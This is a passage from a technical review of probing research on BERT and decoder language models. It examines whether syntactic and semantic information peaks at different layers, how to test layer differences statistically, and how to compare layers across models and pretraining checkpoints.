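Most of the correlation comes from the surface tasks. Sentence length and word content have the two lowest best layers, which would happen by chance one time in 45. The order of the other eight tasks could easily be chance. If we labelled three of them syntactic at random, the best layers would fit the claimed order at least as well in 20 of the 56 possible choices (36%).

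Tau also depends on which layer is best for each task, and that is uncertain. On the tense task, layers 7 and 11 each score 0.1 points below layer 9, a difference of ten sentences. Tau for the eight tasks would be 0.16 if layer 7 had scored highest and 0.31 if layer 11 had.

None of this shows that BERT handles syntax and semantics in the same layers, because with eight tasks only a strong relationship would be detectable. Conneau and colleagues also call the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks somewhat arbitrary.

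### Averages of layer numbers

Niu and colleagues then took the eight tasks that Tenney and colleagues had probed in BERT-large, numbered them by their position in the pipeline, and correlated that position with each of the two summary numbers. They used Pearson's r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Summary number | Pearson's r with pipeline position | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
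|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 | −0.50 to 0.84 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. A standard formula gives the intervals from r and the number of tasks. The interval for the centre of gravity is wide enough to include both a strong correlation and none.

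The correlation for the expected layer is strong, but Niu and colleagues dispute what it means. Gains for tasks later in the pipeline are also spread more evenly over the layers (r = −0.869 between pipeline position and concentration of gains), and this alone pulls the expected layer towards the middle.

Their objection to averaging layer numbers could matter because changing the spacing between layers can change which task comes first. Suppose task A makes all its gain at layer 5, while task B makes half at layer 1 and half at layer 10. Their expected layers are 5 and 5.5, so A comes first. Now suppose each layer above 5 does only half as much processing as each layer below, so that layer 10 belongs at position 7.5 on the scale. B's average falls to 4.25 and B comes first, although the layers are still in the same order. This can't happen if tasks are compared by the layer at which they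 reach half their total gain, because stretching the scale doesn't change which task reaches that point first.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the average is supposed to measure. Layers can be counted, so "on average, the probe needs 5.5 layers" is meaningful. It becomes misleading when the reader takes it as an amount of processing, or as a place in the network where something happens.

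As an alternative, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by gain for each task, with 1 for the largest, and computed Kendall's tau between these ranks and the layer numbers. A high tau means the gains shrink steadily with depth. Part of speech has the highest value (0.659) and relation classification the lowest (0.261), but coreference (0.428) is above semantic roles (0.333) and even constituents (0.413). The correlation between these tau values and pipeline position is −0.793. This correlation is open to the same objection, because it still treats pipeline positions as evenly spaced numbers. Using Kendall's tau instead on the same eight values gives −0.64.

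So much of the trend remains without averaging layer numbers. Niu and colleagues still call the pipeline claim inconclusive at best. They argue that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic more evenly spread.

### Variation between sentences, seeds and probe epochs

Tenney and colleagues' probe learns one set of mixing weights for a whole task. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc that chooses new weights for every sentence, over tokens as well as layers:

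1. At each layer ℓ, a small recurrent network reads the hidden states of the whole sentence and gives each token i a weight aᵢ(ℓ). The weights within a layer sum to one.
2. The probe averages the hidden states with these weights to get one vector per layer, v(ℓ) = Σᵢ aᵢ(ℓ) · hᵢ(ℓ).
3. A second attention step gives each layer a weight b(ℓ), computed from v(ℓ). These weights also sum to one.
4. A classifier predicts the label from Σ b(ℓ) · v(ℓ), summed over the layers.

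They trained GridLoc on the ten sentence-level tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds and recording the weights after each of 30 epochs. These are epochs of the probe's training, not BERT's, so changes between them show how the probe converges and don't show when BERT learned anything.

Taking the best-scoring layer from every seed and epoch gives 600 results per task. The tau between these results and the claimed order is 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks, similar to the reanalysis of the older scores. Niu and colleagues consider this analysis more robust because it has 600 data points, but the 30 epochs of one run are successive states of the same probe, so each task has only 20 independent runs. The analysis also still covers only ten tasks and one BERT model.

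The layer with the largest weight varies a good deal between sentences. Its standard deviation ranges from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense, the task with the nearly flat curve, and is above one layer in six of the ten tasks. The variation also depends on the seed. For detecting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another, and the probe relied mainly on layer 12 for a noticeable group of sentences only with the first seed. In one run on the replaced-word task, the average layer weights settled only around probe epoch 15, so stopping at epoch 5 would have given a different distribution.

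The token weights were much more stable. For most sentences, the probe focused on the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. It focused on the verb or its ending for tense, the swapped words for word order, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. Mohebbi and colleagues had found similar tokens with a gradient-based score. The exception was tree depth, where the probe attended to different kinds of words at different layers. Its average best layer was 3.2 for prepositions and 7.3 for nouns. Niu and colleagues point out that both are parts of speech, which belong to the same stage of the pipeline. They don't know how the pattern relates to tree depth.

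Niu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention weights measure importance. They prefer these weights to accuracy partly because, they argue, attention is not the target of the optimisation and so doesn't overfit. This argument is unconvincing, because training adjusts the attention weights to reduce the same prediction error as the rest of the probe. As with mixing weights, two probes can also distribute their attention differently and still make the same predictions. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from GridLoc rather than BERT. The recurrent network also complicates the token results, because it processes the whole sentence before selecting a token and could find the verb partly through its own computation.

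### Distance between words as an alternative explanation

Even a statistically solid difference between two tasks may have nothing to do with syntax or semantics. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) tests whether context length explains the order of tasks. The paper defines context length as the distance from the first to the last token that the probe has to label. For an entity this is the length of the name, and for a dependency it is the distance between the two words.

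They computed expected layers in BERT-base for seven of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, leaving out part of speech. They trained each probe on examples of all lengths and divided only the test examples by length, into ranges of 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, and 9 or more. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

Within every range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared only the longest dependencies with entities of length 3–5, dependencies came out higher. Made-up numbers show how an average can reverse an order that holds at every length:

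| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 90% | 5.7 |
| Named entities | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

(The average assumes that short and long examples gain equally from context.)

One remedy is to give both tasks the same mix of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues calculated the difference between tasks t₁ and t₂ as

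Σ [E(t₂, c) − E(t₁, c)] · P(c | t₁), summed over the length ranges c

where E is the expected layer and P(c | t₁) is the share of task t₁'s examples in range c. This quantity is called the natural direct effect. For one pair of tasks, it was 86% smaller than the original difference, a change of 0.73 layers. For another, it was more than 50 times larger, which sounds dramatic only because the original gap must have been about 0.02 layers. For some pairs, the order reversed.

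Allowing every possible mix of lengths for each task produces 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the results still rule out 96% of them. Length therefore explains only part of the order. Even when dependencies and entities have the same length, their expected layers differ. Context length is also only a rough measure of the context a task needs. "Disney" is one word long, but a model may need a distant part of the sentence to tell whether it means the company or the man.

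Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied Hewitt and Manning's tree-distance probe and an extension of it to layer 16 of BERT-large and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Accuracy still fell as the two linked words got further apart and as the link got deeper in the tree, while the predictability of the words had little effect. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject from the verb by three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. They tested only one layer of each model, so their results can't show whether accuracy on longer links peaks at a higher layer.

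The same alternative explanation applies to recent evidence for the pipeline. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Penn and two other colleagues avoid probes and examine how a token's direction relates to the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. In early layers, vectors that point the same way as a function word such as "the" tend to be short. When they zeroed the tokens with the strongest such pattern at layer 1 of a fine-tuned BERT, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 91.5% to 6.8%, while zeroing as many random tokens reduced it to 74.0%. At layer 12, zeroing the tokens with the strongest opposite pattern hurt sentiment classification far more than tagging. They interpret this as early syntax and late semantics. But tagging depends mostly on nearby words and sentiment on the whole sentence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of linguistic level from that of distance.

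### A protocol for comparing layers

The first decision is how to split the data. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, no form of a target verb appears in both the training and test sets, so the probe can't succeed by memorising verbs. They did the same for the nouns in the subject-number and object-number tasks. This removes only one shortcut, because other verbs in a sentence usually have the same tense. The majority tense is the right answer in 95.2% of the test sentences, and a classifier that uses only which words occur scores 77.7%. A baseline like this should appear beside the layer curve. For part of speech, researchers can hold out nouns and verbs, but English has too few determiners to hold out, so accuracy on unseen words needs its own curve. Examples from one document should all go on the same side of the split, as in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026).

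Three seeds are common and too few. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* notes that if all three seeds favour the same side, a two-sided sign test still gives p = 0.25. Its own comparison of two small models shows the danger: at the final layer, the differences in probe accuracy were +0.098, +0.001 and −0.020. Six seeds that all agree give p = 0.03, and ten seeds with one exception give p = 0.02. Ten is a reasonable minimum for a linear probe, since the hidden states need computing only once. Each seed should be used at every layer, so that the layers can be compared seed by seed. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) pairs its runs in this way and applies a t-test to five differences:

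t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of seeds. With so few seeds, the test relies heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

Error bars need a label saying what they show. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* states that its bars are standard deviations over three seeds, not confidence intervals. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about two and a half standard deviations each way. Small test sets add more noise. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), the same probe on one Gemma model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 with three different seeds. All the accuracies in that comparison are multiples of 1/48, so the test set probably has 48 items, in which case one more correct answer raises accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

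Researchers should choose the best layer on validation data and score it on test data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on test data inflated the peak score by 3.4 points on average and by 19.1 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be worse. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the layer on validation data separately for each of five data splits, then reports the mean and standard deviation of the test scores.

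A test against shuffled labels can show that a probe beats chance at a given layer, but it doesn't test whether accuracy differs between layers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model beats all 200 shuffled runs at every tested layer from 16 upwards, and its accuracy stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Because the probe beats chance at all of these layers, the test gives no reason to prefer the peak layer to its neighbours.

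To compare two layers, the researcher needs a paired test on the same sentences. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test, which ignores the sentences that both probes get right or both get wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of sentences only the first probe gets right and c the number only the second gets right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On the tense task, a gap of 0.3 points is a net difference of 30 sentences, which is significant only if b + c is at most 234. Each probe makes about 1,000 errors, so the two would have to share roughly 900 of them.

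Zhu and colleagues recommend using enough data to reach a power of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For tense, BERT and static GloVe vectors differed by about 3 points, which 1,024 test sentences were too few to detect but 4,096 were enough. Layers differ by much less. If two layers' probes disagree on 5% of sentences, detecting a gap of 0.3 points with the same power takes about 44,000 test sentences. Zhu and colleagues warn that when a pilot study shows a gap of around half a point, there may be no real difference.

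Comparing every pair of BERT-base's 13 layers takes 78 tests. If all the layers were equally good, about four of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level. It is better to choose the comparison in advance or correct for the number of tests. A bootstrap gives a more direct answer. The researcher draws test sentences at random with replacement, recomputes the whole curve, notes the best layer, and repeats this a thousand times. If the best layer ranges from 6 to 11, the paper should report that range. The same procedure works for F1, expected layers and description length, provided the researcher draws whole sentences rather than single words.

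McNemar's test can't compare two tasks, because they have different test items. To test a claim such as "coreference peaks later than part of speech", the researcher can match the tasks' context lengths as far as possible, bootstrap each task separately, and report an interval for the difference between their peaks.

All these intervals concern one trained model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT-base with different initial weights and orders of training data. Their Multi-Bootstrap draws both models and test sentences with replacement. To compare two layers, a researcher should take both scores from the same model in each draw, so that differences in overall quality between models cancel out. Without several pretraining runs, a researcher can say that layer 8 is better than layer 6 in the released BERT, but not that BERT's training procedure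 tends to produce that result.

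## Comparing layers across different models

Layer 8 is two thirds of the way up BERT-base, one third of the way up BERT-large and a quarter of the way up Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A result such as "syntax peaks at layer 8" is therefore hard to apply to another model without converting the layer number to a fraction of the model's depth. Models also differ in hidden state size, how they split words, training text, and whether a token's hidden state can contain information about later words, and any of these differences can change a layer curve.

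### Relative depth in BERT-base and BERT-large

BERT-base and BERT-large are the simplest pair to compare, because they share an architecture, a training objective and a training corpus. The usual conversion divides the layer number by the number of layers:

relative depth = ℓ / L

Layer 0 is then at 0% and the top layer at 100%. The table below converts the best layers that Liu and colleagues found with linear probes. The last row converts the best layers that Hewitt and Manning found with their tree-distance probe.

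| Relative depth of the best layer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, newspaper text | 50% | 54% and 58% |
| Part of speech, web text | 67% | 63% |
| Parent phrase | 58% | 63% |
| Grandparent phrase | 67% | 67% |
| Dependency label | 67% | 67% |
| Named entity | 75% | 71% |
| Coreference | 92% | 88% |
| Tree distance | 58% | 63% |

The layer numbers differ by 7 to 10, but the relative depths differ by at most 8 percentage points, which is one layer of BERT-base. Probing a 12-layer model can't locate anything more precisely than that, so a 5-point gap between it and a deeper model is not meaningful.

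Two curves can peak at the same relative depth and still have different shapes, as with coreference, where the curve is almost flat in BERT-base but climbs steeply late in BERT-large. To compare whole curves, a researcher can pair layer k of BERT-base with layer 2k of BERT-large. Other pairs of models need interpolation, since layer 7 of a 12-layer model corresponds to layer 18.7 of a 32-layer one. To compare gains over the previous layer, it is better to add them up over each quarter of the network, because if two models improve by the same amount over the same stretch of relative depth, each layer of the deeper model contributes less.

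Some direct evidence supports comparing layers by relative depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from the hidden states of a shallow model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computations over more layers. But they also found that layers in the second half of a network contribute much less to the hidden state than layers in the first half, with a clear transition between the two. The middle layer is therefore not the midpoint of the computation, and a flat curve in the upper half may only mean that those layers change the hidden state little.

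### Width, word pieces and later words

A linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags has about 35,000 parameters on BERT-base and about 92,000 on Llama-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers. The larger probe can memorise more, so a higher score for the wider model may come partly from the probe's size. One remedy is to reduce all hidden states to the same size. Fayyaz and colleagues did this by training a projection to 256 numbers as part of each probe.

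Another common method is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, but it can work badly in some models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani found models whose middle layers have nearly all their variance in one or two directions. Keeping just enough directions to explain 90% of the variance in such a layer could leave a single number per word.

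The scale of the vectors matters too, because most probes penalise large weights. Li and Subramani compute their linear probe's weights in one step:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X has one hidden state per row, Y marks the correct label for each row, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in their experiments). If one model's hidden states are 10 times as long as another's, the probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, and the same λ then has the effect of λ/100. Standardising each dimension on the probe's training data largely removes this difference.

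Tokenisers differ as well. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, and the second model has to combine information from all three tokens before the hidden state of the last one can represent the whole word. This can make a curve rise at a later layer for reasons unrelated to grammar. A second curve, restricted to words that every tokeniser leaves whole, helps show the size of this effect, although most of those words will be frequent.

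The hardest difference to correct for is whether a model uses context from both sides of a word or only from the left. The word "her" is an object pronoun in "I saw her" and a possessive in "I saw her dog". BERT uses both sides, so it can distinguish the two from layer 1. A left-to-right model computes the same hidden state for "her" in both sentences at every layer, so no probe on that hidden state can get both right. A lower part-of-speech score for such a model therefore doesn't show that it has learned less grammar. A fairer comparison would use only examples where the earlier words settle the part of speech, or give the probe the hidden state of the sentence's last token.

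Researchers who download finished models can't equalise their training text. The models Li and Subramani studied were pretrained on between 200 million and 18 trillion tokens. Data alone can change the layer where probing performance peaks, as Liu and colleagues found when they pretrained ELMo's architecture on a small corpus. A difference between BERT and Llama could therefore come from the data as easily as from the architecture.

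### Three training objectives at the same depth

Fayyaz and colleagues compared the base versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which all have 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers but learn from different tasks. BERT fills in masked tokens. XLNet predicts tokens in varying orders, so over many examples it learns from context on both sides. ELECTRA trains two networks together. A generator fills masked positions with predicted tokens, and a discriminator predicts whether the generator replaced each token.

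They trained a separate probe on each layer for five tasks: dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference and relations. They scored the probes by compression instead of using mixing weights, which are misleading for XLNet because its vector norms are uneven. In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, scores are low in the first layers, improve towards the middle and decline towards the top. Overall, the information lies in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. The scores for dependency labels show how large these differences are.

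| Compression, dependency labels | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Layer 2 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Best layer | 15.3 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Layer 12 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Share of the best score lost by layer 12 | 27% | 49% | 16% |

BERT peaks at layer 8 and XLNet at layer 6. The gap is wider for named entities, where BERT peaks at layer 9 and XLNet at layer 4. Fayyaz and colleagues summarise each curve by its centre of gravity, which makes the gap look small. For dependencies, the centre is 6.5 for BERT and 6.1 for XLNet. Subtracting the layer 0 score from every layer first doubles this gap, with centres of 7.0 and 6.2.

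Fayyaz and colleagues explain the differences by what the last layers have to produce. BERT and XLNet must recover the original tokens, which they regard as a surface task, so the upper layers turn context-rich vectors back into something closer to individual words. ELECTRA's discriminator must predict whether a token fits its context, so it needs context-rich vectors through the last layer.

This explanation is plausible for ELECTRA's small decline. It is less convincing for XLNet, which recovers tokens as BERT does but loses almost twice as large a share of its best score. An effect in the last layers also can't explain why XLNet improves so quickly in the first ones, reaching 93% of its best dependency score by layer 3, compared with 70% for BERT. XLNet also uses a different attention mechanism, with separate streams for a token's content and for the prediction, so the training objective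 isn't the only possible cause. Fayyaz and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would require pretraining the same architecture on the same corpus with each objective.

Results from outside the five linguistic tasks support the ordering of the three models. Fayyaz and colleagues trained classifiers on each frozen layer to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The most useful information was in XLNet's lower layers, BERT's middle layers and ELECTRA's higher layers. They saw the same pattern for sentence acceptability and sentiment.

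The choice of metric can also change which model looks better. On relation classification, XLNet has a higher F1 than BERT (82.1 against 80.6) but lower compression (2.97 against 3.04). On coreference, XLNet is again slightly ahead on F1 and clearly behind on compression. The F1 scores come from probes that mix all the layers, while the compression scores come from the best single layer, so XLNet may spread its information over more layers. ELECTRA has the highest score on all five tasks by both metrics, but on named entities its lead in compression is only 16.88 to 16.87.

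### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

The models Fayyaz and colleagues compared all date from 2018 to 2020. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani extended the comparison to 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They probed for a word's lemma (its dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (its grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" share). At every layer, they trained a linear probe and a small network with 64 hidden units for each property, plus a random forest for inflection. When a word had several tokens, all the probes received the last one.

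With the linear probe, accuracy on lemmas starts between 80% and 100% in the first layers and falls with depth in every model. Among the English models, it falls most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, from about 90% to 30%. It falls much less in Pythia-6.9B. But accuracy on inflection stays between 90% and 100% at nearly every layer of nearly every model, and the pattern is the same in the instruction-tuned versions tested.

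The small network recovers more lemmas than the linear probe and loses fewer with depth, so the upper layers still contain some information about the word's identity that a linear probe can't extract. For inflection, the network does no better than the linear probe.

Li and Subramani warn that the lemma probe must choose among thousands of labels, many of them rare, while the inflection probe has only a few. They found that rare forms were the hardest to classify, especially for lemmas. A small loss of detail in the hidden states could therefore cause many errors in the lemma probe and almost none in the inflection probe. A fairer test would restrict the lemma task to a handful of frequent words and give both tasks the same number of examples per label.

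They also ran control tasks, and selectivity for lemmas was close to zero. This is nearly unavoidable because a lemma, like a control label, depends almost entirely on the word type, so the real task and the control task are much the same. By Hewitt and Liang's reasoning, such low selectivity would suggest that the probe is only memorising, but here it doesn't cast doubt on the fall in lemma accuracy. It does mean that the lemma curve measures how easily a probe can recognise words, an ability that Kunz and Kuhlmann had already seen decline with depth in BERT.

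Similarly, the flat inflection curve shows that inflection remains readable across the layers, but gives little evidence of where the model resolves it. In English, the ending of a word like "walked" largely identifies its inflection, and the probe reads the last piece of the word, so layer 0 is already close to sufficient. Some forms are ambiguous without context, such as "walk" in "to walk" and "they walk". A rise across the layers for these forms would show a model working out inflection from context, but Li and Subramani didn't analyse them separately.

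### Differences between languages

In Li and Subramani's results, the lemma curve falls furthest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%, while in Russian it falls only to between 60% and 80%. Inflection is also harder in Turkish, at 85% to 92%. They attribute this to Turkish grammar, which builds words from long chains of suffixes. For each language they included a Goldfish model, one of a set of small models with the same 12-layer architecture and 200 million tokens of training data per language. Differences between these models therefore can't be due to architecture or the amount of training data, but they could still be due to the labelled corpora, which vary in size and in how many lemmas the probe has to distinguish.

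De Vries and colleagues probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT on the same Dutch data. Both models have 12 layers, and in both the tasks followed roughly the same order across layers as in English BERT, but the most informative layers of multilingual BERT came earlier on every task. Because the shift affects every task, it probably has little to do with any one linguistic property. The two models also differ in vocabulary and training text, so it isn't clear that sharing a network among many languages causes the shift.

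Ravishankar and colleagues probed models in French, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. In every language except Finnish, they included XLM, a multilingual model trained partly on pairs of translated sentences. XLM did worse than the other models on almost every task, and they conjectured that it had lost language-specific detail in forming a universal representation. But the version they probed, unlike the other models, had also been fine-tuned on a sentence inference task, which is enough to explain its lower scores on grammar even if training on translations had no effect.

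### Grammaticality and idioms in decoder models

Lemmas and inflection are properties of single words. For a property of whole sentences, the best recent evidence comes from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). They used six decoder models (left-to-right transformers): OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 1 and 8 billion, and Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion.

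One study trained a linear probe to separate 50,000 ordinary sentences from damaged copies, using the hidden state of the last token. The copies were damaged by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. The study used held-out sentences of the same kind to choose the layer, then tested the probe on linguists' collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The middle layers generally did best. On the linguists' collections, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more reliably than the model's own sentence probabilities did.

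This resembles the BERT results. Jawahar and colleagues' test for two swapped words is much like the shuffled sentences, and accuracy on it was highest at 75% of BERT-base's depth. The rise at the start of Wang and colleagues' curves deserves little weight because the last token is usually a punctuation mark, so the score has to start near chance at layer 0, as it does with BERT's classification token. The decline above the middle is more informative, but it doesn't show that the signal is in a single location, because probes on small random samples of numbers from all the layers also performed well above chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over most layers.

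The English probe also worked in other languages without further training. With the larger Gemma model, the probe scored a grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's own probability. The figures were 65% and 47% in Russian, and 67% and 58% in Chinese. The main exception was Dutch sentence pairs that differ in only a word or two, for which the model's own probability was more accurate in all four models tested. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, possibly because so much of the pretraining text is English. The layer Wang and colleagues chose on English data is therefore useful in other languages, though it may not be the best one for them.

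A second study, by Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), seems to show two decoders organised in opposite ways. They trained probes to separate conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", from idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet". In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16, the top quarter of the network. In Gemma-3-1B, it peaked at 85% at layer 0, then declined to about chance at the last layer. They conclude that models of equal size can organise linguistic information in fundamentally different ways.

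The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. With only 40 sentences, 85% means 34 correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. The probe received the average over all tokens, so a peak at layer 0 means that the words alone distinguish the two groups of sentences, which is not evidence about idiomatic meaning. The probe also received only 15 numbers per layer, chosen because they contributed most to the variance. In a model with a few dominant directions, those 15 may have nothing to do with idioms. Bollepally and colleagues' measurements support this concern, since the distance between the two groups in Gemma generally grew up to layer 25 while the probe got worse. A probe on the full vectors, with several hundred sentences and idioms matched to literal uses of the same words, could show whether the two models differ.

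### What carries over from BERT to decoder models

The most direct evidence that BERT's order of tasks also holds in decoders comes from a version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* that has since been revised. In that version, titled *Echoes of BERT* and dated October 2025, Li and Subramani reported results for eight tasks. They concluded that the order persists in models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, with part of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later.

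The version published in July 2026 covers only lemmas and inflection, so it can't be cited for the order of the eight tasks. The curve for lemmas falls and the curve for inflection is flat, but this doesn't put the two properties in order, because inflection isn't tied to a particular layer. A longer 2026 text nevertheless describes the contrast as extending the hierarchical view of transformers.

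Dropping the eight tasks doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, but the objections to the BERT pipeline would still apply to it, above all that the later tasks depend on more distant words. The order in GPT-2 also changed completely when Li, Cotterell and Sachan switched from mixing weights to pruning attention heads. The pipeline order is a reasonable hypothesis for decoders, but there is no good evidence for it yet.

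The fading of word identity is much better supported, because it appears in every model and language that Li and Subramani tested. This means a decoder's part-of-speech curve may decline towards the top for the same reason as BERT's, so conditioning the probe on layer 0 is as useful in Llama as it was in RoBERTa. Results from six decoders support the advantage of the middle layers, but only for grammaticality.

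Neither a layer number nor a relative depth carries over from one model to another. BERT and XLNet have the same number of layers, but their best layers for named entities are five apart, more than 40% of the network. Relative depth is good enough for choosing a few layers to try first in a large model, but a claim about where that model encodes something requires probing every layer.

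## Probing checkpoints to find when a property is learned

Researchers find out when a model learns a property by looking for the pretraining step where the probe's score rises. The step they find can change a lot depending on which checkpoints exist and how they define "learned".

### Setting up the analysis

1. Obtain the checkpoints. Most researchers download a public series, but pretraining a small model is affordable. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, pretrained one for a million steps in eight days, for about $700.
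2. Choose checkpoints that are close together early in pretraining. Doubling the step number each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) is a good default.
3. Train a new probe at each checkpoint, with the same labelled data, probe size, learning rate and number of probe epochs. An old probe may fail on a new checkpoint only because the model has rearranged its hidden states.
4. Include the untrained model at step 0.
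5. Repeat the analysis on models pretrained with different random seeds, not just with different seeds for the probe.
6. Define the onset before looking at the curves.

The choice of probe affects the score at step 0. In a pilot study reported in *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used small neural networks as probes. Even on an untrained RoBERTa, these scored much higher than linear probes, and on some tasks they nearly matched their own highest score. A curve that starts near its maximum can't show learning, so the researchers used linear probes instead.

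Probing every layer, or a learned mixture of layers, is safer than following a single layer, because a falling score at one layer may only mean that the information has moved to another. Numerical precision can matter too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) runs every Pythia checkpoint at 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit precision used in training.

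### How spacing and thresholds move the onset

The table below shows made-up probe accuracies for two tasks. Neither score improves after step 20,000.

| Pretraining step | 0 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Task B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

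Four reasonable definitions of onset give these results:

| Onset is the first checkpoint with | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy of at least 0.60 | 0 | 2,000 |
| accuracy of at least 0.75 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| at least 90% of the best accuracy | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| at least 90% of the total gain over step 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Under the first definition, the untrained model has already learned task A. The second puts A before B, and the last two put B before A. If the researcher had a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps, the last three definitions would all give step 10,000 for both tasks, and the difference in order would disappear.

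Scores can rise quickly during pretraining. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models pretrained with different seeds. They checked whether each model preferred "is" after "the key to the cabinet" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". At step 512, every model got less than 2% of such pairs right. By step 2,000, the median was 96.9%. The scoring makes the change look more sudden than it was, because a pair counts only if both halves are right, and the early models always preferred the singular. The median had fallen to 91.7% by the end of training, so a threshold of "90% of the score" depends on whether the score comes from the best checkpoint or the last one.

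Checkpoints locate an onset only to within an interval. If a score is below the threshold at step 1,000 and above it at the next checkpoint, at step 2,000, it crossed the threshold somewhere between those steps.

The choice of threshold can also affect whether different models seem to learn in the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on prompted tasks during the pretraining of models from four families and compared the order of task onsets between each pair of models.

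| Definition of onset | Mean rank correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 50% of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They explain the gap by noting that a weak model can quickly reach half of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. The gap may also arise partly because tasks that never reach the threshold are all ranked last, so tasks too hard for both models count as agreement about order. Far fewer tasks are ranked last with a relative threshold.

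A fixed accuracy threshold works best for comparing models on the same task, provided the untrained model scores below it. A threshold set as a share of the total gain over step 0 is fairer for comparing tasks with different numbers of labels, but it needs a minimum total gain, or a task that improves only from 50% to 51% will get an onset too. Researchers should report at least two thresholds and be wary of any order of onsets that holds for only one of them. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) avoids a single threshold by fitting a smooth curve to each task's scores and comparing the normalised curves.

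### Studies from 2018 to 2022

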